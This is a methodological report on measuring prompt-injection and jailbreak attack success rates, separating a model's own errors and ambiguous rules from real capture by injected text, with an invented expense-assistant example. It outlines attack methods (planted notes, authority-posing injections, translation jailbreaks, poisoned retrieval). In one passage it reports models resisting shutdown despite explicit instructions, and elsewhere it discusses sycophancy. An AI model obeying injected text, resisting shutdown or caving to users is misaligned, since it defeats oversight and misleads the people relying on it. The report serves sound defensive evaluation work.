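# Telling a language model's own errors from the effect of an attack when measuring attack success

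## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases that a scorer counts as successes for the attacker. Security testers routinely report it, often as a single percentage per model, to compare models, attacks and defences. The scorer may be a person, a few lines of code that search for a phrase, or a second language model used as a judge.

Many of these attacks work through text that the model reads as part of its task. An application built on a language model gives it web pages, emails, uploaded files and the output of other software in the same stream as its instructions. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of such applications to this lack of separation. It compares the problem to the flaw that allows SQL injection, in which attackers enter database commands in a field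 meant only for data. An attacker who can edit a document or a web page can put text there for the model to read, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. "Injected text" here means any text that an attacker places in the model's input, such as a note in a document or a tool result, to change its answer.

The attacks considered here aim to make a model give a particular wrong answer, the lure, rather than to steal data or knock out a service, for example. To score such an attack, a tester chooses the lure for each question in advance, plants the injected text, runs the model and checks whether it answers with the lure. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) gives the standard definition of attack success rate (ASR) for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages in a document collection and passes them to the model with the question. It defines ASR as the fraction of target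 questions that the model answers with the lure. ASR reached 97% on one public question set when the attacker planted five malicious texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million clean ones.

The rule is much the same for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data with a malicious task hidden in it. The testers count a successful hijacking if the agent completes the malicious task.

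Both rules use only the attacked run. When the attacker's goal is a wrong answer, they produce the naive lure rate, which is the share of attacked cases in which the model gives the lure, with no correction for what it does without an attack.

### The expense assistant

For example, a company assistant might be able to approve an expense claim, reject it or escalate it to a person, under the rule "claims must be filed within 30 days". An employee pays for something on 2 March, returns from a trip on 10 March and files the claim on 5 April, 34 days after the purchase and 26 days after the return. The decision in the answer key is "reject". Someone who wants the claim paid has left a note among the receipts urging approval, so the lure is "approve".

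As an invented example, suppose a tester runs the assistant twice on each of 200 cases like this one, once with the note and once without. With the note, the assistant approves 90 claims, so the naive lure rate is 45%. In the clean runs, which leave out the injected note, it approves 60, so the clean lure rate is 30%.

By the usual formula this assistant has an ASR of 45%, and most readers will take that to mean that the note took control of the decision in 45% of cases. For that to be true, every one of the 90 approvals would have had to come out differently with the note gone. But the assistant approves 60 of the same claims when nobody is attacking it. Unless the note somehow put the assistant off all 60 of those and won it over on 90 others, some of the approvals in the attacked runs owe nothing to the note. It may account for as few as 30 of them. (Subtracting the clean rate is the obvious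 correction, and it has conditions of its own.)

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injected text in long documents across four tasks, with 100 synthetic cases per task. In the code-review task, the attacker wants the model to approve a code change. GPT-4o approved 27% of the changes with no attack, and 27% when the attacker appended an instruction. Someone who saw only the second figure would credit the instruction with an effect that the test did not detect, though 100 cases could easily be too few to reveal a small effect. Liu and colleagues say that a nonzero rate in the no-attack condition reflects the task's natural spread of outputs and should not count as successful injection. GPT-4o was still vulnerable to another form of the attack, and approvals rose to 89% when the injected text posed as a message from someone in authority.

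The clean rate matters more when the attacker wants an answer the model might give anyway. In the email task from the same benchmark, the attacker wants a summary that contains a particular link, and GPT-4o never produced the link without an attack. A model has no ordinary reason to write an attacker's web address, so the naive rate is close to the attack's true effect there. But *approve* is one of only two or three answers the task allows, and *qualified* is similarly an expected answer when screening job applicants. Averages over several tasks can hide these differences. On GPT-5.6, the authority attack reached 61% across the four tasks, against 8% with no attack, but the average doesn't show how the 8% was spread among them.

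### Capture

Capture occurs when the injected text causes the model to give a lure answer it would not otherwise have given. For an expense claim, this means the assistant would answer *approve* with the note and something else without it, but a transcript records only one of these two answers.

Suppose the tester opens one of the 90 approvals and reads the assistant's reasoning, which says that the traveller returned 26 days ago, so the claim is in time. The assistant could have written the same sentence in a run without the note. The note may have made the assistant look for a reason to approve, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it, or it may have made no difference. A transcript that cites the note is stronger evidence, but not proof, since the assistant might have approved the claim anyway and cited the note as an extra reason. Reading the transcript more closely can't settle whether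 the note caused the approval, because that depends on what the assistant would have done without it.

Clinical trials face this problem too. A patient who is alive three years after starting a new drug might have been alive on the old one, and nobody can check, so trials compare groups. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the clinical trial as its model for attack success rates, with an example in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. The 65% includes patients who would have survived on the standard treatment, so it is not the share of patients whom the new treatment saved.

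A tester can rerun the same case on a language model without the attack. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, did this for poisoned retrieval. They put 100 questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once with clean passages and once after planting malicious ones. With the smaller of the two amounts of poison they tested, 60 answers from the poisoned run contained the attacker's target, as did 17 from the clean run. They call an answer "newly induced" if the target is absent in the clean run and present in the poisoned one. That was true of 46 answers, and the other 14 of the 60 also contained the target in the clean run. They then deleted the planted passages from the context, left the remaining passages in order and ran the model again. The target disappeared in 45 of the 46 cases.

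This is about as close as one can get to observing capture in a single case, but it still falls slightly short because, as CAISI points out, a model's output can vary between attempts at the same task. When a model samples its answers, a clean run shows only one of the answers it could have given, and it might have accepted on another try a claim that it rejected on this one. Capture rates over many cases are therefore more reliable than verdicts about any one case.

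### Three ways to arrive at the lure

If the note did not cause an approval, something else did. In the expense example there are two candidates.

The assistant may be bad at the task. It may miscount the days between 2 March and 5 April, or confuse the date of the trip with the date of the claim. A scorer that looks only for *approve* cannot distinguish such an error from obedience to a note. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a case where incompetence was counted as attack success. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. One jailbreak they tested translates the harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. They first scored it by keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the attack succeeded on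 100% of requests to the model Vicuna. The success rate was 6% when they used a language-model judge that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. They read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, seemingly because the model treated translation as the task. In those cases the attack changed the model's output but gave the attacker nothing useful.

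The rule may also be at fault. "Within 30 days" has no starting point, so the claim is late if the days are counted from the purchase and in time if they are counted from the return. Whoever wrote the answer key counted from the purchase, but nothing in the rule requires the assistant to do the same. Such a rule is under-determined, meaning that its text permits more than one answer to the case. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar problem. They checked ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak benchmark had classed as violations of provider policies on political activity. Under OpenAI's policy, complying would be a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven and clearly allowed for two. A model that answers the last two has broken no rule, yet the benchmark counts its answers as successful attacks.

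In this report, an endogenous error is a wrong answer that comes from the model's own reading of the task rather than from the attack. The term covers both the miscounted days and the defensible reading that differs from the key, though a defensible reading is arguably not an error. All 60 clean approvals are endogenous errors, but the count does not show how many are of each kind. To find out, someone has to check whether the rule gives only one answer, and rewrite it if it does not.

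The causes can also work together. If the assistant is unsure which of the two starting dates to use, a small influence from the note may be enough to make it accept the claim. This is capture by the definition above, because the assistant would have rejected the claim without the note, though a clearer rule might still have prevented it.

### One name for several quantities

The meaning of "attack success rate" (ASR) varies across the literature, though it has been fairly steady in this report so far. Chouldechova and colleagues think that many published comparisons fail because of this variation. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity that has to be defined. The definition has to include a precise criterion of success and the threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, access, resources and number of tries. Two rates are worth comparing only if the quantities they estimate are comparable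 and each estimate is accurate.

Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, in which the newer method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. For the older method, the experimenters optimised a string of characters to add to each request, then generated a single response. For the newer one, they generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings of the model's sampling parameters, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The two success rates measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the newer method is better.

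They also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a high setting for randomness, and counted a request as a success if any of its 50 responses passed. The success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, but that study used a different judge, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Even so, the result casts doubt on crediting the 88% to the jailbreak.

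Work on injected text varies just as much:

- *Divide and Doubt* (2026) counts a success only if the lure appears in the response and the correct answer does not.
- *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) requires the attacker's string to appear in the arguments of a real tool call, so that mere talk does not count.
- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a public competition with over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, required a harmful action that also passed a concealment test. Success rates ran from 0.5% to 8.5% by model.
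- *CPInj* (2026) takes the examples that the model answered correctly before the attack and reports the share that turn incorrect, whether or not the new answer is one the attacker wanted.
- *AttackEval* (2026) reports the share of attack prompts that get past a filter, whatever the model then does with them.

For the expense assistant, the *CPInj* formula would drop the 60 claims approved in the clean runs and count a change from *reject* to *escalate* as a success for the attacker. The *AttackEval* formula could give an attack success rate of 100% for an assistant that ignores every note.

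Even under the same written criterion, the scoring method can change the attack success rate substantially. Dahal and Xiong counted their 60 poisoned answers by searching for the target string. A language-model judge used to check whether answers endorsed the target found 35 and classed nine as uncertain. String matching also counts answers that mention the planted claim in order to reject it.

### What to repair

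The company that runs the expense assistant has money for one repair. If it reads the 45% as capture, it will buy a filter that strips notes out of attachments. Even if the filter works perfectly, approvals will fall only from 90 to about 60, the measured rate will settle near 30%, and the company will wrongly conclude that the filter is letting some notes through. The remaining approvals come from errors the assistant was already making before the attack, which no defence against injected text can fix. If the assistant is counting from the return date, the company can fix this by changing a few words in the expense policy. If the assistant cannot count days, the company needs a better model or a date calculator.

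The reverse mistake is also possible, because a defence can change what a model does when nobody is attacking. In the code-review task of Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no attack, approved 13% of changes without a defence and 29% with a protective instruction added to its prompt. A tester who measured only attacked runs would have missed this increase, and could not have separated the defence's effect on the attack from its effect on how readily the model approves changes.

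## Checking that the rules give one answer

The expense assistant approved 60 of 200 claims with no note present. That number alone does not show whether the model is weak or the company's policy is badly written. The tester should find out before running any attack, because someone who looks for ambiguous claims afterwards already knows where the attack succeeded and will find it hard to judge all the claims by the same standard.

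### Readers who have not seen the key

First, several people each answer the case alone. They see the rule, the facts of the case and the possible answers, but not the answer key, the lure or the injected text. For the expense claim, they would see "claims must be filed within 30 days", the three dates, and the options *approve*, *reject* and *escalate*. They should use only that text. Finance staff, for example, may all count the 30 days from the purchase date because their department always has, and they would then agree because of a custom that nobody has told the assistant about.

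Collecting one label per reader loses information, because a reader who writes *reject* may have noticed that *approve* was also defensible. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task that *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) calls closely analogous to judging whether a policy permits a case. Their agreement on ambiguous sentences was poor, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.12 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.67 when the experimenters reworded the sentences so that each had one meaning. Most annotators could also see more than one meaning when asked, and on average 93.7% of them accepted every true reading of a sentence.

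The readers also marked a distractor as plausible 46.7% of the time, so showing readers a second interpretation and asking whether it is plausible will overstate how ambiguous the text is. It is safer to collect each reader's own answer first, then ask whether the text allows another answer and which words allow it.

The tester should write down every disagreement, with each reader's reason, before the readers discuss it. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the reasons into three classes: uncertainty in the meaning of the sentence, under-specified guidelines, and annotator behaviour. A miscount of the days belongs in the last class, and the tester can correct it. A reader who asks "30 days from what?" has found a fault in the rule. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats under-specified guidelines as a flaw in task design, which clearer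 instructions can often fix, and lists unclear reference to time as one subtype.

Discussion does not settle every disagreement between annotators. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), human annotators and six language-model judges checked formulas that a model had translated from English. The annotators still disagreed about one translation after discussing it, so the experimenters recorded it as unresolved and excluded it, leaving 598 agreed labels. All six model judges had marked that translation incorrect. A panel of models is cheaper than a panel of people, but agreement among the models is weak evidence that a text has only one reading.

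When the text doesn't settle a case, the answer key records its author's reading. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) distinguishes careless mislabelling from items that have no clear correct label, either because the guidelines are unclear or because annotators legitimately disagree. Correcting the key fixes a careless label, but not the ambiguity in "within 30 days". That case has no correct label, so an approval that counts the days from the return date may not be an error.

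The problem also affects rules written for AI systems. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* describes earlier work on "constitutions" (lists of principles in ordinary language) in which different executors of the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. Its conclusion was that principles can be evaluated only together with whoever interprets them.

### Hard item or second reading

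Next, the tester runs the model on the clean items and counts how often it picks each option, because accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the wrong answers concentrate on the lure. If the model often picks the lure in clean runs, the lure may be a tempting mistake on a hard item, or it may be correct on a second legitimate reading.

If a model's errors concentrate on one wrong option, the question may have a second reading, but this is only a hint, because a model that doesn't know the answer can also favor one wrong option. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 959 multiple-choice questions. Each question had a correct answer, a lure, two other wrong answers and an option for insufficient information. With no supporting text, the models chose the lure 22.6% of the time and the other two wrong answers 20.7% of the time combined, so the lure was about twice as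 popular as either of the others. Adding a sentence that stated the correct fact reduced the lure rate to 0.6%, which shows that the questions were clear enough and the models had mostly not known the answers.

The expense assistant can be tested in a similar way. The tester keeps the rule unchanged and adds a line to the case file saying that the employee filed 34 days after the purchase and 26 days after the return. Including both counts avoids favoring either reading of the rule. If the approvals stop, the assistant had been miscounting the days. If they continue, miscounting was not the cause, and the tester should change the rule instead.

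Suppose the tester rewrites the rule as "claims must be filed within 30 days of purchase" and runs the same 200 cases again without the note. In this invented example, approvals fall from 60 to 10, and the clean lure rate falls from 30% to 5%. At least 50 of the 60 claims approved under the old wording now get a different answer. A few might have changed on any rerun, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall this large, so most of the apparent errors came from leaving out the words "of purchase".

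The result of the first rewording is not conclusive, because mentioning the purchase might help the assistant pick the right dates to subtract and so partly correct an arithmetic mistake. The tester can check by writing the rule the other way, "within 30 days of return", which makes *approve* the right answer for all these claims. An assistant that follows the text should now approve nearly all of them. If it still approves only a small minority, the clause has little effect on its answers, even if the first rewording suggested otherwise.

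The assistant's written reasoning cannot show whether the note caused an approval, but in a clean run it can help distinguish a reading of the rule ("filed 26 days after return") from a miscount ("filed 29 days after purchase"). Models do not always give the reasoning that produced their answers, so this evidence should support the reruns, not replace them.

Sometimes a behaviour persists under a clear rule, so ambiguity cannot fully explain it. In experiments on shutdown, a model has a task to finish and learns that the machine is about to stop it. A model that interferes may be pursuing its own survival, or it may have judged "finish the task" the more important of two conflicting instructions. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Interference depended on how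 strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, but some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even with an explicit instruction not to. Unclear wording poorly explains those trials, though they don't establish a survival drive, since a model can give too much weight to finishing its task.

In the same experiments, models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A tester who rewords the expense rule and also moves it to another part of the prompt will therefore not know which change affected the results.

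### MisleadQA

Wang and colleagues went to unusual trouble to build questions with one right answer, and their results show what kinds of error remain when the question is clear. Each question fixes a scope, meaning the entity, time and place it is about. One asks for the minimum wage in Nebraska on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. The lure is $5.15, the rate a year later. The experimenters then wrote three short statements to go with the question:

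- a correct one, which gives $4.25 for 1997
- a true one that is out of scope, which gives $5.15 for 1998
- a false one, which gives $5.15 for 1997

The out-of-scope statement and the false one support the same lure, so the experimenters could compare their effects using the same question and options.

The 1,100 candidate questions came from a public database of economic statistics and three existing question sets. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, checked every candidate against six criteria, including that it have only one correct answer. At least one of the models flagged 266 candidates. A human reviewer examined these, found no confirmed problem in 155, and excluded 64. The rest needed revision or further checking, so the experimenters withheld them, along with a few others. That left 959 questions in the main set and 25 in a supplement.

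Astra flagged 118 candidates and Opus flagged 239, with only 91 in common, so the two models were not interchangeable as screeners. Neither flagged any of the 400 minimum-wage questions, which the experimenters had generated from official records with fixed templates. Losses were highest among questions whose answers depend on a condition, such as whether a film's release date means the digital download or the disc. Only 25 of 100 such candidates reached the release, compared with 959 of 1,000 in the other categories. The expense rule is similar because its deadline depends on which event it is counted from. If this pattern holds elsewhere, conditional rules will be among the hardest items to make unambiguous.

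Six annotators then audited a sample of 150 questions from the main set, with two people on each, and passed 149. The other question was about a Jamie Elliott, but its supporting text described a James Harry Elliott. This audit was narrower than the procedure above. The annotators saw the correct answer and the lure, and checked that each statement supported its intended answer. They did not try to answer the questions themselves before seeing the answers, and they assumed the source facts were correct. The evidence that each question has a single right answer therefore comes mainly from the earlier screening and the records themselves.

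To measure the effect of the statements on each model, Wang and colleagues used only the questions it had answered correctly without supporting text. This clean-correct subset contained 388 to 512 of the 959 questions, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer, averaged over the six models.

| Text supplied | Questions | Correct | Lure | Insufficient information | Other wrong answer |
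|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 959 | 47.9 | 22.6 | 8.8 | 20.7 |
| Correct | All 959 | 98.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Out-of-scope | Clean-correct | 56.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| False | Clean-correct | 17.9 | 75.4 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| Out-of-scope and correct | Clean-correct* | 98.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| False and correct | Clean-correct* | 77.1 | 21.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

*Only questions that the model also answered correctly with the correct statement alone, which are more than 99% of the clean-correct subset.

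A true but out-of-scope statement, one about the wrong year, place or entity, moved the models to the lure on 29.3% of questions that they had just answered correctly. One model, OLMo-2-13B, raises this average with a rate of 72.8%, and the mean of the other five is 20.6%. The false statement moved the models to the lure on 75.4% of questions. It differs from the out-of-scope statement in both truth and scope, so the gap between the two rates can't be attributed to falsehood alone.

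The correct statement almost removed the effect of the out-of-scope statement, which is consistent with it. When the correct statement was paired with the false one, which it contradicts, the order mattered a good deal. Models chose the lure 3.9% of the time when the correct statement came first and 38.1% of the time when the false one came first.

In a separate test on 200 questions, Wang and colleagues checked whether the models noticed the wrong year by asking them whether each statement applied to the question. The models recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope statements as not applicable, although every statement named its scope outright. On clean-correct questions, a model still chose the lure 20.3% of the time when it had judged the out-of-scope statement correctly, compared with 66.1% when it had judged that the statement applied. The judgement and the answer came from separate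 requests, so a model that can spot the mismatch when asked may not have spotted it while answering.

The reworded expense rule counts the deadline from the purchase, so the return date in the file is true but irrelevant to the deadline, and it happens to favour the lure. Some of the ten remaining approvals may come from that date. They would be real errors, since the rule now gives one answer, and they could occur without an attack or an arithmetic mistake.

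An instruction to use only applicable text reduced lures but also lowered accuracy. When only the out-of-scope statement was present, the instruction cut the lure rate from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% because the models now mostly chose "insufficient information", as the instruction required. When the correct statement was present, accuracy also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%. A tester who records only lures would miss these drops in accuracy.

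Two cautions apply to these rates. The models were open-weight ones of 8 to 32 billion parameters, answering without extended reasoning, and larger systems may do better. The rates also depend on how one selects the clean-correct questions: on the 200-question subset, requiring a correct answer under three different orderings of the options lowered the lure rate for out-of-scope statements from 27.7% to 18.4%. (A later section takes up the bias that comes from selecting on a single clean run.)

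### Screening out the target answer

Benchmarks for poisoned retrieval often deal with a high clean lure rate by removing the questions that cause it before the attack. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) drew 500 questions at random from each of their question collections. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer, they had GPT-4o-mini generate an answer different from the correct one as the target, their term for the lure. They ran all 500 through the unattacked system, discarded those whose answer already matched the target, and sampled 100 from the rest.

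This makes the clean lure rate zero on the screening run. This selection does not require the model to be right, unlike the one in MisleadQA. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, the unattacked system answered 82% of the selected questions correctly. Its answers to the other 18% were wrong but did not match the target.

The screening works well to avoid crediting the attack with an answer the system was already giving, but it doesn't show that a question has only one right answer. A search query that omits a date may have several, and a made-up "wrong" answer could be right for another year. Such a question passes the screening if the system happens to give the answer in the key that day. A planted text with little influence could then move the system to another defensible answer, and the scorer would count this as a success for the attacker. The result also applies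 only to the system used for the screening. The default system used GPT-4o-mini, and even without an attack, a different model may give the target answer to questions where GPT-4o-mini did not.

Zhang and colleagues faced a harder case with attacks meant to make the system reply "I don't know" whenever a question contains a trigger phrase. Adding the triggers often produced that reply even when the database contained no poisoned text. They could not find 100 questions that passed the screening for every type of attack, so they chose a separate set for each type. Success rates for different types therefore come from different questions, and the researchers compare attacks only within a type.

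Anyone who screens questions this way should report how many the filter removed. For the expense assistant, it would have removed about 60 of the 200 claims, and a reader who saw only the remaining 140 would not learn that the policy had a gap.

### Drop the item, clarify the rule or keep both readings

The simplest response is to drop items for which the rules don't give one answer. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for the benchmark in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, where a model referees a tabletop role-playing game. The model decides whether a player's action needs a dice roll, and the player may try to talk it out of requiring one. They kept only scenarios in which several human referees agreed that the action needed a roll, and left out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation, where rulings vary between referees.

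Even so, their 22 models ruled wrongly on 3.6% of plainly worded actions, and individual models ranged from 0.1% to 12.4%. Chen and colleagues say that ambiguous scenarios or labels may be partly responsible. The error rate was 17.1% when the player gave a specious argument for skipping the roll, so the 3.6% is not negligible by comparison. The errors on plain wording also depended on which model wrote the scenario. Among scenarios that needed a roll, the models wrongly waived it in 6.7% of those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash and only 0.3% of those written by GPT-5.4.

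The larger objection to dropping items is that deployed systems will meet such cases anyway. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not settle the question for social interactions. Ordinary test material contains ambiguity too. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* cites a 2019 finding that 20% of examples across several datasets were significantly ambiguous. The dropped items may also be the ones where attacks work best, in which case the benchmark would make an assistant look safer than it is.

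Clarifying the rule keeps the cases in the test, but the 5% clean lure rate applies only to the new wording. If the legal department requires the old wording, the assistant will still approve 30% of these claims without any attack. A new round of readers should also check the new wording, because agreement in the 2023 experiment on ambiguous sentences reached only 0.67 after rewording.

If nobody can change an ambiguous rule, the tester can choose a case that has the same answer under either reading. A claim filed 60 days after the purchase and 52 days after the return is late whichever date the deadline runs from, so *approve* is wrong under the policy as it stands. The test then no longer covers claims close to the deadline, which are presumably the ones people argue about.

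The remaining option is to keep the item without assuming it has one right answer. The tester records every answer that the readers found defensible and reports these items separately. *Escalate* should get credit here, because sending an unclear case to a person may be the best thing the assistant can do. An attack can still succeed on such an item. If the assistant approves 30% of ambiguous claims without the note and many more with it, the note is influencing decisions, even if a reasonable clerk could have made every one of those approvals.

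Checking that the rules give one answer takes more runs. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* separates the indecision of a single reader from disagreement between readers who are each sure of their answer, and a clean lure rate of 30% can hide a similar difference. The assistant might approve the same 60 of 200 claims on every run, or it might approve each of the 200 on about 30% of runs. In the first case, a verdict that changes when the note appears is good evidence of capture, but in the second, many verdicts will change with or without the note.

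To learn what the note does to an assistant with a clear policy, the company should test the new wording. To decide whether to leave the assistant running under the old policy, it needs to include the ambiguous claims in the test, in roughly the proportion that employees file them. If it can do both, it can run each wording with and without the note. This four-way comparison also shows whether the vague rule makes the attack more effective.

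## Choosing the control conditions

Running each claim with and without the note shows how many more claims the assistant approves with it, but not which part of the note causes the extra approvals. The note makes the file longer, contains an order to the assistant, may prompt it to check the claim again, and names the decision the attacker wants. Any of these could turn a rejection into an approval.

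If the note only distracts the assistant into approving, that still counts as capture, but the fix is different. A filter that looks for instructions won't stop a long hotel invoice from having the same effect, and honest employees with bulky files will get wrong approvals too. Control conditions keep some features of the attack and leave out others, to distinguish distraction from following the note's instructions.

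### Five conditions

For the expense assistant, the tester can run each claim in up to five ways:

- The clean run has no added text.
- The neutral condition adds a note of the attack's length, in the same place, about something unrelated, such as the hotel's breakfast hours.
- The placebo condition adds a note with the attack's form but no target. If the attack claims to come from a manager and demands a decision at once, so does the placebo, but it doesn't say which decision.
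- The opposite-target condition keeps the attack's wording but asks for a different option, here *escalate*.
- The attack asks for *approve*.

*Reject* would be a weaker choice for the opposite target. The assistant already rejects most of these claims, so the note could change fewer of its answers.

Suppose the tester runs all five conditions on the 200 claims under the old wording of the rule. The clean and attacked approvals are the same as before, and the other numbers are also made up.

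| Condition | Approve | Reject | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 130 | 10 |
| Neutral | 62 | 124 | 14 |
| Placebo | 72 | 104 | 24 |
| Opposite target | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Attack | 90 | 98 | 12 |

Each pair of conditions answers a different question.

| Comparison | Change in approvals | What it measures | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral minus clean | +2 | Extra text in that place | Length, position, interruption |
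| Placebo minus neutral | +10 | The attack's form | Tone, claimed authority, the order to decide, the prompt to reconsider |
| Placebo minus clean | +12 | The whole note except its target | Length and form |
| Attack minus placebo | +18 | Naming *approve* | Obeying the request and reacting to the word |
| Attack minus neutral | +28 | Form and target together | The share due to each |
| Attack minus clean | +30 | The note's whole effect | Length, form and target |
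| Opposite target minus placebo | −22 | Naming *escalate* | Obeying the request and reacting to the word |
| Attack minus opposite target | +40 | Which option the note names | Approvals gained from one note and lost to the other |

Here 12 of the 30 extra approvals appear even when the note asks for no particular decision. A tester with only clean and attacked runs would have attributed all 30 to the request for approval. The last comparison overstates the request's effect even more, at 40, because the escalation note also removes ten approvals that the assistant would ordinarily have given.

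The escalation note raises escalations from 10 to 80, so this assistant follows notes in general. If it had followed only the note asking for approval, the tester might suspect that the attack works because the assistant was already close to approving. The placebo raises both approvals and escalations, so it seems to disrupt the assistant's decisions rather than push them toward a particular outcome.

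### Text that asks for nothing

Irrelevant text can cause many errors on its own. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) attacked several versions of Laya, an open model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. They made 81 kinds of edit to 566 synthetic items, which a language model had written and labelled. Adding 100 to 300 words of neutral boilerplate, with no instruction in it, made the released version fail on 18.6% of the items it had answered correctly before the edit. The figure was 15.9% for a version that Khan and P had fine-tuned. If the only control were a run on the unedited items, an attack embedded in that much text would appear to have caused those errors.

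A control condition with a short neutral sentence can also change how an experiment is interpreted. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up a right answer because the user disagrees. In one test, a user argued for a wrong option, and Llama-3.1-8B gave in on 59.5% of runs. It gave in on 68.2% when the user also asked for a concise answer, and on 70.0% when a filler sentence of nearly the same length replaced that request. The request for brevity therefore had no more effect than the filler. Without the filler condition, the results would have suggested that asking for brevity makes the model more likely to give in.

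The filler changed the rate by little more than a point at most on the two Qwen models in the same test. The Llama result comes from only 38 questions. The filler was also not perfectly neutral, because the user mentions having looked at the question again that evening, which a model could take as a sign that the user is sure. A second filler on an unrelated subject would help separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

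An attack may also prompt the model to reconsider its answer, and reconsidering alone can change it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice exam questions separately. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, always starting from its own first answer. Copies changed their answers 36.98% of the time when they only reflected on them, 46.85% when they saw the other copies' answers, and 50.56% when they also saw the other copies' reasoning. Without the reflection condition, a researcher would attribute the full 46.85% to seeing the other copies' answers, which added about ten percentage points.

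Those rates are high partly because the experimenters chose questions on which the copies already disagreed. The wording of the second request also affects how often answers change. On a separate set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when told explicitly to reconsider. If the note tells the expense assistant to double-check its decision, the placebo should too, because an ordinary clean run contains no such request.

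### Naming the answer

Most injected text gives an order and names an option. Khan and P tested these two elements separately. For the items each model had answered correctly without any edit, the table gives the percentage on which the model chose the attacker's option.

| Added text | Released Laya | Fine-tuned Laya |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| An order that names no option | 5.2 | 2.0 |
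| The option's name alone | 22.2 | 7.1 |
| A sentence denying that the option is right | 31.9 | 3.4 |
| A harmless mention of the option | 40.4 | 13.8 |
| An order that names the option (average of five) | 49.6 | 24.1 |

An order that names no option has a small effect of its own, which a placebo condition would detect. Khan and P conclude that such an order moves answers no more than an unrelated word does, which is nearly right. The order moves 3.3 and 2.0 points more answers than the word does, and both gaps are tiny next to the effect of a full injection. But the 2.0-point gap, on the fine-tuned model, comes from about ten items moved by the order and none by the word, which is unlikely to be chance.

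The effects of the order and the name are not additive. On the released model, the figures for the order alone and the name alone sum to 27.4%, compared with 49.6% for an order that names the option. The difference between attack and placebo therefore measures what the name adds to an order, not what it would do in an ordinary sentence.

In the tests with denials and harmless mentions, the released model often chose an option because the text mentioned it, even to say it was wrong. A placebo note that tells the expense assistant *not* to approve, or a neutral note about an "approved hotel", may therefore be a weak attack. Khan and P also pasted in the description of the attacker's option without its name, and the released model still chose that option on 25.1% of items, so a note saying that everything was "well within the deadline" is risky too. Laya is a small classifier, and a model that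 reasons about the file may be less affected by a stray word, but there is no downside to leaving the word out.

Gupta and colleagues found the same ingredient hidden in an existing benchmark. SycEval tests whether a model gives in more when a user objects before it has answered or after, and reports that early objections work better. At the two mildest of its four levels of objection, however, the early version names an answer and the late version only says that the model is wrong. Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing version, a late objection that names an answer, and measured how often the model's final answer matched the user's. On Llama-3.1-8B, in SycEval's own free-response format, their results were:

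- Early objections beat late ones by 12.4 points in the original comparison.
- Naming an answer in the late objection raised the rate by 26.8 points.
- With an answer named in both, early objections did worse by 14.4 points.

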